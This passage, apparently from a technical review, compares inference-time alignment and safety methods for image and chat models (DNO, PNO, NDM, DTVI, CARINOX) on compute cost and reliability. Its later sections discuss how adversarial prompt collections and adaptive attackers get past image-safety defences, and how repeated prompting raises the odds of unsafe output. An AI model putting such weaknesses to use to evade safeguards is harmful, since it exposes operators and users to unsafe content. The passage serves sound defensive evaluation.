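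DDPO needs training but, unlike TSA, it doesn't run a search for each request or check the reply. A small network takes the frozen model's internal representation of the prompt and produces one extra vector, which the program inserts partway through the model. When Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector on the same data, attacks on Openchat succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 1% for DDPO. This supports TSA's premise that the correction should depend on the request, but it also suggests that a model can learn such corrections in advance.

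## What the methods cost compared with fine-tuning

TSA runs a new search for every flagged prompt, whereas the defence that Obidov and colleagues built for chat models is trained once and then adds little computing time to each reply. Similarly, for image models, fine-tuning takes GPU-hours once per model and scorer, while a search takes computing time for every image.

### Where the time goes

Suppose that a plain image takes $t_0$ seconds and the search needs $K$ iterations. In each iteration the program runs the sampler forwards, runs every step a second time because gradient checkpointing threw away the intermediate results, and works backwards. With frozen weights, the backward pass costs only about as much as a forward one, since the program can skip the gradients for the weights. As a rule of thumb,

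$$t_{\text{search}}\approx3Kt_0$$

$t_0$ depends on the number of sampling steps. With guidance and 50 steps, a plain image takes 100 network evaluations. Each search iteration takes about 300, so 50 iterations take about 15,000. Zhai and colleagues' timings are close to this threefold ratio. Their 50 iterations took five minutes, or 6 seconds each, compared with about 2.4 seconds for a plain image.

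Under the same rule, the fair baseline for a search with $K$ iterations is the best of $3K$ images generated without optimisation, and the search should beat it. The faster methods each reduce one part of the computation. ReNO uses single-step generators, noise hypernetworks move the optimisation to an earlier training stage, and DTO does not differentiate through the network.

### DNO against fine-tuning in 2024

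Tang and colleagues compared DNO with three fine-tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. AlignProp and DDPO (unrelated to the chat defence of the same name) are the reward-based methods from the first section, and SPIN-Diffusion learns from a fixed preference dataset. All times are for one A800, a data-centre graphics card. DNO used 50 sampling steps unless the table gives another number.

| Method | Time | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
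|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2 s per image | 5.367 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 20 h of training | 6.248 | 0.276 | 22.00 |
| DDPO | 56 h of training | 7.180 | 0.287 | – |
| AlignProp | 12 h of training | 8.940 | 0.330 | – |
| Best-of-N | 10 min per image | 6.531 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DNO | 1 min per image | 5.754 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 min per image | 7.202 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
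| DNO | 5 min per image | 8.587 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| DNO, 25 steps | 1 min per image | 6.381 | 0.293 | 23.02 |
| DNO, 20 steps | 1 min per image | 6.773 | 0.306 | 23.69 |

The training times are estimates, and Tang and colleagues took the fine-tuned models' scores from those methods' own papers, so the comparison is approximate. On the Aesthetic Score, DNO matched DDPO after three minutes and came close to AlignProp after five. Loss-guided diffusion, an inference-time method that needs less computation, adjusts each sampling step using an estimated gradient. All three of its scores were slightly lower than the plain model's.

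With 50 steps, DNO achieves little in the first minute, which by the rule of thumb allows only about ten iterations. Best-of-N would probably do better in the same time. Ten minutes are enough for about 300 plain images, and the best of them scored 1.16 points above the average Aesthetic Score. If scores are normally distributed, that is 2.9 standard deviations. The best of the 30 images that fit into one minute would then be 2.0 standard deviations above the average, at about 6.2, compared with 5.75 for DNO. By the same estimate, best-of-N would also be ahead on HPSv2 and PickScore.

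With 20 sampling steps instead of 50, DNO can run 2.5 times as many iterations in a minute, and its one-minute results beat ten minutes of best-of-N on all three scores. On HPSv2 and PickScore, they also beat three minutes of DNO with 50 steps. Fewer steps also speed up best-of-N, but using 75 candidates instead of 30 would add only about 0.14 to its Aesthetic Score. Tang and colleagues consider 15 to 25 steps enough for good images and used 50 mainly to match other papers.

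The break-even formula from the HyperAlign comparison divides the training time by the extra seconds that the search takes per image. For DDPO against three minutes of DNO, which reach almost the same Aesthetic Score, it gives

$$N=\frac{56\times3600}{180-2}\approx1{,}130$$

For AlignProp against five minutes of DNO,

$$N=\frac{12\times3600}{300-2}\approx145$$

and at that point DNO's score is still slightly lower. A designer who wants a few dozen images would finish sooner with DNO, but a service with even a hundred users would pass 145 images almost at once. Tang and colleagues call DNO's extra time a worthwhile trade-off for a wide range of applications. Their own figures support that only for small numbers of images per scorer.

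### PNO's cost depends on how often it runs

PNO starts its search only when Q16 rejects the first image. On an A100, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 2.5 seconds to generate one image without PNO. Peng and colleagues describe PNO's average time as comparable to the 24.5 seconds needed to generate ten images. For more than 60% of the I2P prompts, PNO found a safe image within three iterations, in under 20 seconds.

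If a share $p$ of requests needs optimising, the average time per request is

$$\bar t=(1-p)\times2.5+p\times25$$

If 1% of requests are flagged, the average request takes 2.7 seconds. At 3%, the share of images from everyday COCO captions that Q16 flagged, the average is 3.2 seconds. If every request is flagged, it is 25 seconds, ten times the normal time. Somebody who deliberately sends prompts that get flagged could therefore use up a lot of an operator's computing time.

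The 25-second figure may be too low. In the ablation, PNO needed 6.55 iterations on average. At $3\times2.5=7.5$ seconds each, that is about 49 seconds, not counting the five starting draws. If 1% of prompts are flagged, even 50 seconds per optimised image would raise the average only to 3.0 seconds, though users whose prompts are flagged would notice the difference much more.

Memory is harder to average out, because a card must have enough for the largest job it may receive. Peng and colleagues measured these peaks:

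| Model | Plain generation | With PNO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 GB | 13 GB |
| SDXL | 23 GB | 40 GB |
| FLUX | 35 GB | 68 GB |

Most of the increase in memory use comes from the intermediate results needed to differentiate the network. The long noise trajectory adds little, since the 50 latents that checkpointing has to store for Stable Diffusion 1.5 take up only about 3 MB. FLUX alone fits on a 40 GB card, but with PNO it needs an 80 GB card. An operator could avoid buying large cards for all traffic by sending only flagged requests to them.

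Peng and colleagues call the overhead marginal, which is fair for the average request on a service with mostly harmless prompts. Suppose safety fine-tuning took 12 hours on one GPU, as AlignProp did. If 1% of requests are flagged, PNO adds an average of 0.225 seconds per request, so its added time would reach 12 hours after 192,000 requests. If every request were flagged, it would reach 12 hours after 1,920. PNO already checks its images, whereas a fine-tuned model would need a separate check.

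### What fine-tuning costs now

Peng and colleagues also argue, citing a 2023 method, that fine-tuning even Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes four to eight A100 GPUs. Researchers have since moved to larger models and harder goals, and training has become much more efficient.

The usual reference point is Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from 2025. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model with 2.5 billion parameters, from 0.63 to 0.95. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, cites the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, who says this took about 2,000 hours on A800 cards. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, reached 0.95 in 90 hours on the faster H100 and describe this as 4.6 times more efficient than Flow-GRPO.

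That ratio implies about 414 H100-hours for Flow-GRPO. Even if one H100 did the work of three A800s, this would be only about 1,240 A800-hours, so the two estimates of Flow-GRPO's compute disagree. Any break-even point that depends on them is uncertain by at least the factor by which they differ.

Most of the saving comes from how each method estimates the probability that the model would produce a given image. Flow-GRPO computes it from the whole sampling path, so it has to store that path and use a sampler that adds random noise. Choi and colleagues estimate it from the finished image alone, with a version of the ordinary training loss, so they can use a deterministic sampler with as few as ten steps. They also train without guidance, which halves the computation for each sample.

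Other recent papers report similar amounts of compute. *DeFlowCritic* (2026) reports about 8 H100-hours to train a reward model that can score half-finished images, and another 90 to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with it. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a method called AWM that matched Flow-GRPO while training 8 to 24 times faster. Longer AWM runs took 79 GPU-hours for text rendering and 205 for PickScore. *FlowAWR* (2026) reports that one training update of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 0.13 to 0.25 GPU-hours, less than half of what an earlier variant of Flow-GRPO needed.

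Larger models take more compute per update. *Flow-Factory* (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev on eight H200 GPUs and cut the time per step from 144 to 83 seconds, mainly by computing the prompt embeddings once and storing them. At the faster speed, a hundred steps take about 18 GPU-hours.

Most of these runs still use eight GPUs, which supports Peng and colleagues' point about hardware, but 90 GPU-hours on eight GPUs take only about 11 hours. Training on example images, without a reward, needs even less compute. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) fine-tuned adapters for FLUX.1-dev on a single 96 GB workstation GPU in an estimated 14 to 21 hours for one domain.

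### Break-even at current prices

Bhatnagar compared the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with best-of-16 from the original model, using a vision-language model to pick the image. One image took 1.75 seconds on an A100, and the picker added only 0.04 seconds per image, so best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds. The fine-tuned model ran at normal speed. Bhatnagar counted A800-hours as A100-hours and each H100-hour as three. Together with the 2024 figures, this gives:

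| Fine-tuning | Search it replaces | Pays for itself after |
|---|---|---|
| AlignProp, 12 h | DNO, 5 min | 145 images |
| DDPO, 56 h | DNO, 3 min | 1,130 images |
| Choi and colleagues' method, 270 h | Best-of-16, 28.7 s | 36,000 images |
| Flow-GRPO, 2,000 h | Best-of-16, 28.7 s | 267,000 images |

The later figures are higher because the training runs were longer and best-of-16 uses much less compute per image than DNO. At 10,000 requests a day, a service would recover the compute used for the smaller training run in under four days and for Flow-GRPO in about four weeks.

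In Zhang and colleagues' gradient-search tests on an H100, DNO took 427 seconds per image and DTO took 17. At those speeds, a 90-hour fine-tuning run would take less time overall than searching after roughly 760 images with DNO, or 21,000 with DTO. These searches ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is much smaller than the model that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned. Each search would take longer on the larger model, so fine-tuning would save time after fewer images.

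The formula assumes that both routes give equally good images. In Bhatnagar's tests, whether they did depended on the prompt. Over all 398 prompts, people judged 70.4% of the best-of-16 images correct, compared with 75.9% of single images from the fine-tuned model. For prompts that did not ask for a position, the two were about equal. When the prompt asked for one object to the left of another, for instance, the fine-tuned model was right 92% of the time, while a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for 52% of prompts.

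For 20 prompts, only the fine-tuned model produced a correct image within 128 tries. The original model solved half of them when given 1,024 tries, which take about half an hour per prompt, so searching plain samples is a poor substitute for fine-tuning on such prompts. Fine-tuning also makes the images less varied. By Bhatnagar's measure, 32 images of one prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different ones before fine-tuning and 3.1 after.

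### When each choice makes sense

Fine-tuning is the better choice when one scorer will be used for many images. Fine-tuned models take no longer to generate an image than the original, and some are faster. Bhatnagar notes that one of these, DiffusionNFT, needs no guidance, which halves the compute per image.

**Many scorers or frequent new models** favour a search, because the break-even count starts again with each combination. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, make this argument and propose a compromise, AlignGraft. They fine-tune a small model once and use the change to steer a larger, frozen one. Newer models predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, instead of the noise. At each step AlignGraft adds the difference between the small model's velocities after and before fine-tuning:

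$$v^*=v_{\text{large}}+w\,\big(v_{\text{small, tuned}}-v_{\text{small}}\big)$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the bracketed term is zero and the large model runs as usual. With $w=2$, the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the small fine-tuned model's 0.93. On prompts about position, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.91.

AlignGraft needs two extra forward passes through the small model per step, but no backward pass or scorer. If the time per pass is proportional to the number of parameters, sampling with the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 times as long as it would without AlignGraft. The models must share a latent space, so the method works only within a model family. Xie, Zhang and Gong acknowledge that an operator with high volume and one fixed reward could train the result into the large model's weights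 instead.

An operator using PNO can adapt to new rules by swapping its classifier, without training anything. This is a weaker argument for searching now that training is faster. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), one of the developers fine-tuned a model by comparing 3,200 pairs of its images over about four hours, without a reward model. With automatic scorers, their method reached the same reward 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO, or 5 times faster when both used ten sampling steps in training. An operator could therefore fine-tune a model for a new rule within a day or so and use a search in the meantime, although one person's choices are a narrow basis for a safety policy.

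Only the provider of a closed model can fine-tune it or run gradient search on it, unless the provider offers training as a service. Gradient-free methods, such as those in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms*, treat the model as a black box but still need control over its noise. A customer who can only send prompts and receive images is limited to best-of-N and to rewriting the prompt, as SPOT and DiSCO do.

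The waiting time also depends on whether the work can run in parallel. Sixteen independent candidates can run on sixteen cards, so a best-of-16 user may wait only about two seconds, while the operator pays for all sixteen images. Each gradient step needs the result of the previous one, so extra cards cannot shorten a DNO or PNO run in the same way. Xie and colleagues, who developed HyperAlign, put the delay for a single image on current transformer-based models at several minutes or more. Someone preparing one picture for print may accept that, but few people would in a chat application. With PNO, the delay would fall on users whose prompts were flagged, including those whose harmless images Q16 had rejected by mistake.

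## How reliable the methods are across prompts

PNO's running time depends on the prompt, and so does the output quality of all these methods. Averages over a whole test set hide these differences. A safety method may leave a holiday snapshot unchanged, correct the output of a crude request and still fail on a prompt written to deceive it. A method that makes portraits more attractive may never put a cup to the left of a plate when the prompt asks for it.

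### Harmless prompts

For the image safety methods, almost all the evidence on harmless prompts comes from COCO captions. PNO barely changed the images for these captions in Peng and colleagues' own test, but Lee and colleagues found much more damage when they reran the method.

Both groups measured the damage with FID and the CLIP score, which can miss mistakes that any user would notice. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues checked this in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) using TIFA, a benchmark that turns each prompt into questions about its objects, counts and relations and has a model answer them from the image. They tested methods that fine-tune the text encoder. With one of these, DES, FID was slightly better than the original model's and the CLIP score fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. But the TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, with a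 13% drop on prompts about food.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to fine-tuning, which moved the prompt embeddings closer together. DES reduced the embeddings' average squared distance from their mean to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for the food prompts. This presumably makes it harder for the image model to distinguish "three dogs" from "two dogs". Methods that leave harmless prompts unchanged avoid this problem, but any method that alters every embedding could have it, and the usual measures would not reveal it.

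COCO also says little about harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, which the chat-model tests did include.

Preference methods are used mostly on harmless prompts, where it matters how often the optimised image is worse than the original. Win rates measure this, but average scores, like those in Zhang and colleagues' common test of DTO and its rivals, do not. When the target was the Aesthetic Score, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to unoptimised ones in 60% of comparisons, so for about two prompts in five the user would have waited five minutes for an image that GPT-4o did not prefer to the original.

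### Openly unsafe prompts

When a prompt names the unsafe content, the risk is easy to recognise, but it is hard to decide what to draw instead. Few image tests evaluate such prompts separately. Most prompts in I2P, the usual source of unsafe prompts, look harmless as text, so PNO's low failure rate on it reflects how well PNO handles implied content as much as how well it handles open requests.

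Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested chat models in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* and say that their method can neutralise every flagged reply on standard benchmarks. Their results for direct harmful requests support this claim for every model except Gemma.

Nobody has a good measure of how much of an openly unsafe request the corrected image keeps. The CLIP score compares the image with the original prompt, including the part that should be removed, so even a perfect correction lowers the score. Comparing the image with a safe version of the prompt, such as "a clothed woman" for "a naked woman", would be fairer.

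Results also vary with the kind of harm and with the model. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), a concept-erasure method, cut the share of violent images that Q16 flagged from 38.2% to 4.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 23.8% to 12.0% on FLUX. The reductions for harassment were smaller on both models. Many guidance methods address several harms at once by steering away from an average of all the harmful categories. The 2026 conference paper *When Safety Collides* reports that this can reduce one kind of harm while making another worse.

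### Content that the prompt only implies

Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes produces sexual images for prompts that just contain the word "Japanese" or "Asian", because of associations in its training data. A filter that reads the prompt can't catch these cases, since the prompt contains nothing sexual. Commercial systems had the same weakness. *Position* (2024), a study of prompts that hint at content without naming it, found unsafe images in 27% of cases for Midjourney and 18% for DALL-E 3, though both systems have changed a good deal since.

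*UniNDM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the noise that the network predicts to detect the implied content. It extends *NDM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) to newer transformer-based image models and adds a theoretical account of why the detector works. The design and results below are those of *NDM* on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The sampler takes a single step, with the guidance scale raised to 12.5 to strengthen the prompt's influence. The detector compresses the predicted noise to two numbers and then to one, which it compares with a threshold. This takes about a second, compared with 12 seconds for a classifier that needs the finished image. On I2P and three sets of adversarial prompts, the detector scored between 93.5% and 96%, while Stable Diffusion's image checker scored between 41% and 69%.

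If the detector flags a prompt, the system can refuse it or try to correct the image. For a correction, a language model writes a negative prompt to suit the request, and an optimiser adjusts the initial noise. It uses no scorer. For each meaningful word $i$, the program adds up the cross-attention weights $M_i$ over the region $\Omega_i$ where that word has most influence, and then reduces the largest total:

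$$\mathcal L=\max_i\sum_{(x,y)\in\Omega_i}M_i[x,y]$$

The optimiser stops when the loss has fallen to 70% of its initial value, or after 30 iterations. Sun and colleagues reason that the dominant word in a prompt is often the explicit one. This is least convincing for the prompts the method was built for, which only imply sexual content and may contain no explicit word. If there is none, the optimiser would weaken the main subject instead.

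Even so, the noise step helps. On I2P's sexual prompts, NudeNet flagged 60.7% of the plain model's images, 33.1% with a fixed negative prompt, 20.5% with the noise step added and 9.7% with the full method. The table gives the share flagged on each prompt set, with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion for comparison:

| Prompts | Plain model | NDM, refusing | NDM, correcting | Safe Latent Diffusion |
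|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual (931) | 60.7% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| SneakyPrompt, natural words (200) | 76.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell (79) | 78.5% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | 90.9% | 4.0% | 31.7% | 26.9% |

Safe Latent Diffusion did slightly better on three of the four sets, but it lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.3 to 27.3, while NDM lowered it to 30.8.

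The detector's figures are probably too good. Sun and colleagues trained it on 500 of I2P's sexual prompts and 500 COCO captions, then tested it on all 931 of I2P's sexual prompts, so the training and test sets seem to overlap. The detector may also have learned to tell plain photo captions from I2P's ornate style. Testing it on harmless prompts in that style would show whether it had.

### Adversarial prompts

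PNO was tested on only 50 adversarial prompts. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) used 732, from four collections, and 1,400 I2P prompts. It is based on the premise that a text encoder mixes information between words, which spreads the unsafe meaning over the whole prompt embedding, so a defence that edits single words can miss it.

DTVI therefore edits the whole embedding $X$, which has one row per token. For each of seven harm categories it has a direction $w_c$, and it removes the part of every row that lies along that direction:

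$$X'=X-\lambda\sum_c(Xw_c)\,w_c^\top$$

The directions come from a linear classifier trained only on unsafe prompts, so the violence direction separates violence from other harms rather than from harmless text. A second step compensates by subtracting the average difference between matched unsafe and safe prompts. The program then limits the total change to 10% of the embedding's length.

DTVI also edits the features $h$ in the network's cross-attention layers while the image takes shape. With $v_c$ for the unsafe direction in those features,

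$$\tilde h=h-\sum_c\max\big(0,\;\beta\,h\cdot v_c\big)\,v_c$$

At the default $\beta=2$, the edit reverses the unsafe component rather than just removing it. It leaves the weights frozen but changes more than the model's inputs.

Tan and colleagues report the share of unsafe images that the defence removes, $(N_b-N_d)/N_b$, where $N_b$ is the number the plain model makes and $N_d$ is the number that remain with the defence. On sexual content DTVI averaged 94.4%, ranging from 86.7% on the P4D collection to 98.8% on SneakyPrompt. On the violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell it reached only 62.4%, leaving about 74 of 197 unsafe images. In PNO's small test on the same kind of prompt, the outside judges flagged 86% fewer images than for the plain model. The two tests used different judges and samples, but the gap suggests that checking the finished image, as PNO does, is worth the extra time.

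The ablation does not support the argument about whole embeddings. Editing only the embedding removed 80% of the unsafe images on I2P's sexual prompts, 56% on MMA-Diffusion and 27% on P4D. Editing only the visual features removed 74%, 90% and 69% respectively. The embedding edit therefore worked best on natural prompts and poorly on the adversarial prompts that were the reason for proposing it.

Some rival methods, which change the model's weights, produced more unsafe images than the plain model. SafeGen produced 38% more on I2P's sexual prompts. Tan and colleagues inspected 124 such cases from three methods by hand and confirmed that 77 were unsafe, so their automatic judge was wrong about the other 47. They conclude that the effect is real, which seems right. The judge's general error rate is probably lower, because these were unusual cases.

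### One strength for every prompt

DTVI applies the same correction to every prompt, harmless or not. On COCO captions, its images differed clearly from the unmodified model's, with an FID of 20.5 between the two sets. The equivalent FID for SafeRedir, which intervenes only when it detects a risk, was 4.4. Tan and colleagues accept this larger change because a selective defence gives no protection when its detector misses a prompt.

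*SafeGuide* (ICLR 2026), by contrast, reports that unsafe content emerges at different phases of sampling for different prompts. A fixed correction is therefore too strong for harmless prompts, whose images it degrades, and too weak for malicious ones. SafeGuide varies the correction's strength over the sampling steps along a bell-shaped curve. A small network sets the timing of the peak and the strength of the correction based on the prompt, and is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that takes risk into account. *SP-Guard* (2025) uses a simpler rule. It estimates each prompt's risk from the predicted noise, scales the correction to match, and concentrates it in the early steps and the risky parts of the image.

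The trade-off bound from the SPOT paper supports the selective approach, since changing the images for harmless prompts does not improve safety. Tan and colleagues reasonably worry that the detector will miss prompts, but NDM's results suggest that detection is not always the main source of failures. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, refusing everything the detector flagged left 4% unsafe, while correcting the same prompts left 32%.

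DTVI's results also depend heavily on the strength of its correction. Relaxing the 10% limit improved safety from 68% to 93% over the range tested, but worsened FID from 15 to 28. Raising $\lambda$ above 0.6 made almost no difference. Because safety kept improving as the limit was relaxed, the limit is a likelier reason for this than Tan and colleagues' explanation that the correction was already strong enough.

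PNO and TSA don't need to predict the risk. They keep adjusting until the output scores well enough, so a difficult prompt automatically gets more correction than an easy one. However, they are slow and depend entirely on the scorer.

### Scenes with several objects

Models often get prompts wrong when they ask for several objects in particular colours, numbers or positions. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) examined why searching the noise does not always help. They ran ReNO and a best-of-N method on SD-Turbo, both with ImageReward as the scorer. After repeated updates, ReNO's images still lacked a requested mouse or showed a round rug instead of a rectangular one. Best-of-N also left objects out. The explanation is that ReNO's gradient ascent climbs to the nearest peak in the score, which may be low, while best-of-N's random draws can miss the high peaks. The five example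 prompts for each method show that both failures happen, but are too few to show how often.

CARINOX combines the two approaches. It draws five noise arrays, improves each one for 50 iterations and returns the best result. The score is the sum of HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2), ImageReward, VQAScore and DA Score, which asks a model about each object and its attributes. Kasaei and colleagues also tested the parts separately: CARINX only selects, and CARINO optimises a single start. On SD-Turbo, with scores from 0 to 1, they obtained:

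| Method | Colour | Number | 2D position | Mean of eight categories | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| CARINX | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.47 | – |
| ReNO | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| CARINO | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| CARINOX | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Measured by the mean of the automatic scores, a single start gives 90% of CARINOX's gain, and the same is true of the two other generators. In human ratings from seven annotators on 200 prompts, the extra starts contribute more, supplying over a quarter of the gain. Averaged over the three generators, the automatic scores rose by 0.19 on both this benchmark and HRS. In the journal version's abstract, Kasaei and colleagues report smaller gains of 16% and 11%. CARINOX took 60 seconds per image and 33 GB of memory, compared with 20 seconds and 15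 GB for ReNO.

The starting point may matter so much because the settings keep the search close to it, so the search can only refine the composition it starts with. Each iteration sums four gradients, each clipped to a length of at most 0.01, and uses a step size of 1. With the settings as printed, the scorers can therefore move the noise by at most 2 units in 50 iterations, while two random draws are about 181 units apart.

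Best-of-N has no such limit, but it needs many draws when successes are rare. If one image in a hundred is right, it takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one, and the scorer then has to rank a correct image first.

### Four sources of failure

An image can score highly and still be wrong because **the scorer is wrong**. Kasaei and colleagues compared twelve scorers with human ratings, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. For colour, DA Score reached 0.77 and HPS only 0.22. For complex prompts, VQAScore was best at 0.64. No scorer was reliable for the number of objects or for depth, where the best correlations were 0.53 and 0.43. The CLIP score was never among the top three. For safety, the clearest case is Q16, which fails to recognise most explicit nudity. More searching does not correct a scorer's errors and can make the results worse, because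 a longer search is more likely to find images that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

In other cases **the search stops early**. PNO and SPOT both stop after a set number of attempts, even if no image has passed. PNO can also stop too soon because it accepts an image that Q16 rates as barely more likely safe than not. Fresh starting noise or a stricter threshold may help. Running the search longer can move the image too far from the prompt, which is partly why Peng and colleagues stop early.

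The third failure is that **the image drifts from the prompt**. MIRA documents this in images optimised for preference scores, and PNO is vulnerable to it because its loss does not depend on the prompt. Drift can also spoil an image that contains everything requested. When Kasaei and colleagues did not clip each gradient separately, a black dog and a brown cat had the right colours but looked waxy and misshapen.

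Finally, **the base model may be unable to generate what the prompt asks for**. Bhatnagar's hardest prompts came close to this limit, and even CARINOX scored only 0.26 on 2D position. A search over noise can only choose among images the model can generate. If none of them is right, the optimiser keeps raising the score in other ways, so a limit of the model can look like a fault in the scorer. DNO's image for a prompt about a fly, which scored highly but contained no fly, may be an example.

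An operator can partly tell these causes apart. If people reject images that score well, the scorer is at fault. If several new starting points give better results, the search was stuck. If hundreds of ordinary samples contain nothing suitable, a different model or fine-tuning is the better remedy.

### How the tests measure reliability

PNO's failure rate was 1% by the classifier it optimised for and 5% by outside judges, which shows why results should also be checked with scorers that weren't used in the optimisation. But a scorer can influence a result even if it isn't used in the optimisation. Kasaei and colleagues chose their four scorers by how well they matched human ratings on T2I-CompBench++, then used the same benchmark for their main test. That benchmark also checks colours much as DA Score does, by asking a model about pairs of objects and attributes. The improvement is probably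 not just an artefact of this overlap, since separate human ratings and gains on HRS also support it.

Average scores can make a method look more reliable than it is, because partly correct images also earn points. Annotators in the CARINOX study gave 2 points out of 3 to an image that had all the objects but the wrong positions or colours. For 2D position on SD-Turbo, CARINOX averaged 0.80, or 2.4 points, which means that between 40% and 80% of the ratings were for a fully correct image. For complex prompts it averaged 0.62, or 1.86 points, which a method could reach without getting a single image completely right.

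A safety method can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time on a few prompts. A failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails once in a hundred tries, or that one prompt in a hundred always fails. Tests with one image per prompt cannot distinguish these cases. Even in the first case, someone who submits the same prompt 20 times has an 18% chance of getting at least one unsafe image. Repeated tries matter in practice, because Sun and colleagues found that the same sexual prompt gave explicit images with some initial noise and not with other noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* has a better design for measuring this, in which five people labelled images from 100 prompts with 20 random seeds each, or 2,000 images per method. Sun and colleagues ran three trials of each method and reported the best, although the worst would be more useful for judging safety.

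Small prompt sets often contain fewer useful test cases than their size suggests. Tan and colleagues used 200 harassment prompts, but judging by their reported percentages, the plain model made only about 36 unsafe images from them. DTVI removed 78% of these. With so few images, the true figure could be between about 62% and 88%, which includes the 69% for Safe Latent Diffusion.

The largest gap in these tests is that they mostly use **attacks that ignore the defence**, taken from public collections of adversarial prompts made for undefended models or other safeguards. Sun and colleagues chose a stronger setting for one collection because its prompts were more explicit, which an operator could not do without knowing the attack beforehand. A determined attacker would try prompts on the defended system and keep the ones that got through. NDM's single threshold and DTVI's fixed directions would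 not change in response, while with PNO and TSA the attacker would also have to get past the check on the finished output. In Sun and colleagues' test, 31.7% of the existing MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced a flagged image after NDM's correction, and an attacker who had studied the defence would probably do better.
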